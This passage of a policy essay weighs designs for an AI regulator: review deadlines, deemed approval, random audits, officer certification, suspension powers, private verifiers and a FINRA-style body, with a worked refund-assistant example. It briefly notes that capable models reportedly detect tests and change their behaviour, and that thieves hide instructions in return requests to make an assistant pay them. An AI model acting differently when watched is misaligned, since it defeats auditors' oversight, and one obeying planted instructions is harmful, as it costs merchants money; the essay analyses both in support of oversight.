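If the waiting period starts on the day of filing, companies gain by filing early and completing the file later. If it starts only when the agency accepts the file as complete, an overworked agency can stall by never accepting it. One compromise is to give staff five working days to send a single list of what is missing. If they miss that deadline, the period runs from the day of filing.

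Testers also need access to the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) points out that companies currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time. The review period should start when testers have working access and pause if they lose it. Otherwise, an interruption like the one the UK institute had in September would reduce the time available for testing.

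A company may change its product during the review. If it retrains its model on day 20, the agency's test results will be for a version that is never sold. The company could file a digital fingerprint of the version under review, and the review period would restart if it wanted to sell a different one. Companies would reasonably object to holding back security fixes for a month, so the law would need an exception for urgent repairs, which some companies would use for changes that aren't urgent.

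A clock that starts shortly before public release may start too late for frontier models. ARI counts a developer's internal use of a model as deployment because a model can become dangerous inside the company before any customer sees it.

### What silence does

If a regulator doesn't decide by its deadline, the law can treat the product as approved, refused or provisionally permitted. Treating it as refused lets the applicant appeal, but the appeal body must then judge a model that the expert agency never assessed.

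With provisional permission, a company might launch a shopping assistant to 5% of its customers for 90 days, without the power to make payments. The agency would get evidence from real use, which tests before release can't provide, and the company would have a reason to keep answering the agency's questions.

The difficulty with a temporary permission is what happens on day 91 if the agency still hasn't decided. If the permission becomes permanent, the law is deemed approval with a longer wait. If it expires, people lose a product they have started to rely on because the agency didn't act. Expiry seems better for riskier products, because the company and its customers will press the agency for a decision. But neither option works for a model that anyone can download, since the copies stay in use after the permission ends.

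### Whether silence gives legal protection

A law can let a company sell a product without giving the company a defence in court when the product hurts someone. The company needs to know that the sale is legal, but it has a much weaker claim to protection from lawsuits by injured customers if nobody examined the product.

Supporters of legal protection argue that it encourages companies to invite scrutiny, but it can do so only if the protection depends on scrutiny. A jury can weigh what an auditor tested, but when a product is approved because a deadline expired, the approval provides no findings to weigh. The statute should therefore bar companies from citing the agency's silence as evidence of safety. ARI would go further and deny developers any immunity or favourable presumption even after the government has examined them.

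This would disadvantage careful companies, which could not use their clearance to end a weak lawsuit early and might pay more for insurance. They could still show the court their own tests.

### Random audits

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for random checks. These checks also let the agency estimate how common false certifications are. Suppose companies file 2,000 certifications for low-risk products in a year and the agency tests 100 at random. If eight are false, the share of all filings that are false is probably between about 4% and 15%. Even that wide a range would distinguish a scheme that mostly works from one like Safe Harbor, where most members failed a basic test. A company that files five times a year would have about a 23% chance of at least one audit.

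Auditing a sample of products before launch delays the companies that happen to be chosen while their rivals go ahead. Auditing after launch avoids this delay but lets some dangerous products reach the market first. The agency should test every major frontier model rather than a sample, because there may be only about 16 a year.

An auditor also needs to see how the product normally behaves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that capable models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Auditors could reduce this problem by buying some products anonymously and using them as ordinary customers do.

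### A named officer's liability

An officer who could go to prison for signing a false certificate has a personal reason not to sign it, whereas shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine. Since 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion and all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

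"Safe" has no agreed meaning for an AI model, whereas financial accounts have agreed rules. A company officer should therefore certify facts, such as which version the company tested, how, and with what results. ARI's rules on reporting automated research would punish knowingly false statements but protect developers that find and correct their own mistakes in good faith. The same balance would suit safety certifications, because otherwise a company that discovers an error has a reason to keep quiet.

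A company might also give the job of signing the certificate to someone too junior to delay a launch, so the law could require that the officer have that power. Thomas suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on evaluations. If the licence were valid at other companies, an officer could more easily refuse to sign a bad certificate and leave.

### Public filings

Publication lets competitors and researchers check claims that an agency has no time to read. Official testers can also depend on it. According to UA.News' *New York launches independent AI testing program*, New York's new AI testing centre has more than 80 researchers but can analyse only information that companies make public.

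Voluntary disclosure can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a rival that discloses little avoids this risk. Requiring every company to answer the same questions removes much of that disadvantage. Some test results still have to stay confidential, because a detailed description of a weakness could help attackers.

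Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. ARI would put every developer's safety framework in a public catalogue but keep detailed filings on automated AI research confidential.

The regulator should always disclose whether its staff examined a product or it was approved because the deadline passed, since this matters to buyers and reveals no trade secrets.

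### Power to suspend a product later

An AI regulator would need a broader power than the CFTC's stay, because a product can turn out to be dangerous even if its certificate was entirely true.

The main proposals differ on whether the government can act before it goes to court.

| Proposal | Who can halt a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Named senior officials, at once | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
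| California's expert report | State officials, at once | The developer can ask a court to block the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The risk must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Under the plan described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The plan needs legislation. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports Anthropic's proposed thresholds and adds that developers might pay the evaluators who judge whether a model meets them.

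Immediate orders make sense for cyberattacks, which can spread within hours. But officials could misuse them to punish a company they dislike, and a sudden shutdown could leave hospitals without software they depend on. ARI's 72-hour limit deals with misuse better than it deals with sudden shutdowns. Suspending only the dangerous function would often help with both.

### Independent verification organisations

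Some proposals would move much of the review outside the agency. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed one called "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight. The regulators would compete to find better ways of checking whether developers achieve those outcomes.

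The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". A developer that joins a certified private body gets a shield against lawsuits. If one member's safety failure causes the government to decertify the body, every member can lose the shield, so developers have a reason to choose a strict body. The nonprofit Fathom turned this idea into model legislation that uses independent verification organisations.

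Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators and can update their methods faster. But in an earlier article, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas argues that a government body could confirm the verifiers' results only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. The body could reduce this duplication by repeating only a sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

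#### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a consumer-protection law, sets up a voluntary pilot for verifying AI models. From October 2027 until March 2031, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to verify models, according to the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026).

The law has each organization applying to be a verifier propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with ways to measure it and target levels, although Fathom (2026) says the state sets the safety goals under this framework. The state will therefore influence these goals mainly by deciding which applications to approve. If the department lacks the expertise to challenge a weak definition, the verifiers will in practice set the goals as well as check whether they are met.

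The law lets a company use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the verification covered. The company loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. Verification is no defence when the state takes action.

Verifiers must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. The department can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, which may be too soon to see whether verified models cause less harm.

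#### SB 813 in California

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, after losing most of its controversial provisions. The successive texts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The first version to cover AI would have had private bodies certify models, and certification would have given developers a full defence against injury claims. The next version gave them only a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

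The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. It tells a state agency to set criteria for designating verifiers, and an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline forward to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from evaluating their own earlier work.

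A late change to SB 813 narrowed what its audits cover. An earlier draft defined the audits as checks on whether a model meets minimum requirements such as safety and reliability. The final text refers instead to the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law. A company could have excellent controls and still sell a dangerous model if state law doesn't address the danger.

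#### Who chooses the referee?

AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations likens these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

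Supporters answer that independence depends on more than who pays. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* quotes Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, who says what matters is "whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences". SB 813 requires verifiers to manage conflicts of interest and forbids fees that depend on the result. The state can also withdraw a verifier's designation.

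Pira's test is the right one, but these rules don't meet it. A verifier on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract after an honest report, and Gujarat's plants could drop their auditors in the same way. The threat of losing a designation will deter a verifier only if someone rechecks its work.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, praises the September White House accord for letting developers choose auditors that need no government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing and keeps the rules flexible. Licensing can keep out good newcomers, but the state could drop the licence and still assign the auditors, so this is a weak argument for letting developers choose.

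Some supporters now seem to accept much of the objection. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on California's November report, which recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The report would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

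ARI offers a more gradual plan. The government would do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. Later, each developer would undergo both a government examination and one by a verifier of its choice. If the market matured, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would mostly replace the government's examiners. A marked difference between the two findings would trigger a review. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. That limit can't be very tight in a small market, because if only five developers buy verification, every verifier must get at least 20% of its income from one of them.

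AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so they have a much better incentive than a verifier does to assess it accurately. But Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, so insurers might not be able to cover the disasters that matter most.

### A FINRA-style body

FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by the SEC, that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms must join and fund it. Thomas proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026, mainly to stop competition from eroding safety. A developer that spends longer on testing loses customers to one that doesn't, but no developer is at a disadvantage if all must follow the same rules.

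Under Thomas's July design, models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if the developer uses them only internally. The body's staff would test models and inspect companies. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to a government supervisor, then to a federal court. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The supervisor would develop from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and could write a rule itself if the body did not produce an adequate one. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for everything, including engineers' salaries of about $1 million a year each.

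Other versions are less detailed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants independent technical experts to review models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first but would later need the review to release a model in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the White House was reviewing the plan and it was unclear which tests the regulator would require or who would pay.

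Critics worry that the industry would control its own regulator. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Thomas acknowledges FINRA's failures, including the Bernie Madoff fraud, but argues that about a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than over 3,000 brokers. They would be, but each developer would also have far more influence over its regulator than each broker has over FINRA.

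The design also has to survive a constitutional challenge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules can't bind anyone unless the government approves them. A court may read this requirement strictly. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write horse racing rules, because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them.

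Enforcement raises the same issue. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that suspended a developer's main model before any official had reviewed the order might face a similar ruling. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sees a serious argument for delegating to private experts, because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But he warns, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the recurring failures of audited self-regulation.

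Deemed approval could make the constitutional problem worse. If the SEC misses its final deadline on a FINRA rule, the law treats the rule as approved. Thomas would also let minor rule changes take effect immediately and give the supervisor time to suspend them. If an AI rule took effect only because the supervisor had said nothing, a developer could argue that no part of the government had approved it.

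### When should silence be enough?

Reviewing a product before release is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose a product has probability *p* of a serious fault, reviewers catch a share *q* of faults, and an uncaught fault causes harm *H*. Review pays if:

*p* × *q* × *H* > cost of review + cost of delay

If a tool that writes hotel descriptions has a 1% chance of a serious fault, reviewers catch 80% of faults, and review and delay together cost $10,000, a serious fault would have to cause more than $1.25 million in harm to justify review. The tool is unlikely to do that much damage before someone corrects it.

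The best argument for deemed approval of low-risk products is that reviewing them takes time that staff could spend on dangerous ones, and that a long queue hurts small companies most, because they may run out of money while they wait. A deadline also stops officials from blocking a product by ignoring it. Even if nobody reads a filing, the regulator has a record of who sells the product and whom to contact if it fails. For the simplest products, the law could drop the waiting period and require only registration.

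Frontier models cost more to review, but they could also do far more harm. Suppose a review costs $2.4 million, in line with the Institute for Progress's testing budget, and a month's delay costs society $100 million. With the same 1% chance of a serious fault and 80% chance that review catches it, the harm would have to exceed $12.8 billion for review to be worthwhile. If the chance of a serious fault were only 1 in 10,000, the harm would have to exceed about $1.3 trillion. A pandemic could do that much harm, and Covid-19 cost the world economy several times as much. Affirmative approval can therefore be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided reviewers can spot the danger.

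Compensation and recalls also work badly for harm on this scale. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards. So few frontier models come out each year that an agency could realistically examine each one.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes testing before public release a minimum condition for any federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have independent auditors verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

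The main danger of requiring affirmative approval is that officials could keep a good model off the market for months, through incompetence or for political reasons. A deadline would still help, provided that the model wasn't automatically approved when the agency missed it. Instead, the law could require the agency to publish its reasons for the delay and allow the developer to ask a court to order a prompt decision.

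### One update under two regimes

Suppose a company called Pellworth sells an AI assistant that answers customers of online shops. An update lets the assistant send refunds of up to $200 to any bank account without staff approval. Pellworth certifies that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations will end with a refund to the wrong person. But the company tested only the previous version, in which shop staff still approved each refund.

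Under a bare 30-day deemed-approval law, Pellworth files its update on Monday 1 March. Nobody opens the file, the update counts as approved when 31 March ends, and Pellworth launches it the next day. The assistant turns out to mix up customers who have two open orders. It sends money to the wrong person in about 1 conversation in 500, or 100 of the 50,000 conversations each month.

The tiered design keeps frontier models under affirmative approval and lets simple products register. Pellworth's update falls in between because it can move money, but the company can repay any losses. Staff check the file against a list and find that the fingerprint on the test report belongs to the old version. They tell Pellworth on 8 March, and the company repeats the tests, discovers the mix-up, fixes it and files again on 22 March. The 30-day period starts then, and the update launches on 22 April, three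 weeks later than it would have under the law alone.

Another flaw in both versions lets thieves get the assistant to pay them by hiding an instruction in a return request. The tiered design audits 10% of filings at random, and its testers would find this flaw in about 70% of audits, so the chance of catching it before launch is about 7%. Suppose it goes undetected, and in June thieves start stealing $20,000 a day. Pellworth thinks the problem is minor and leaves refunds switched on.

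| | Bare 30-day deemed approval | Tiered design |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the wrong version | Missed | Caught by the completeness check |
| Hidden instructions | Missed | 7% chance of being caught before launch |
| Stopping the thefts | 30 days, after notice and a hearing | Two days, by a stay on refunds only |
| Money stolen | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| If victims sue | Pellworth can argue that the agency approved the update | Pellworth can't cite the agency's silence |
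| Wait before launch | 31 days | 52 days, or 31 if the first file had been complete |

In September, the developer of the underlying model retrains it, and the assistant starts to approve refunds it should refuse. Neither regime catches this, because Pellworth hasn't changed its own software and so doesn't file anything. To catch it, the law would have to treat a supplier's change as a change to the product, and every company that used the model might then have to file at once.

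The bare law costs the agency almost nothing. If the tiered design received 1,000 filings a year and each check took four hours, the agency would need two or three full-time staff to do the checks. A hundred audits at $50,000 each would add $5 million. The completeness check and the stay are cheap and produce most of the savings in this example. The audits would be worth their cost only if they deterred false certifications and showed how common those are.
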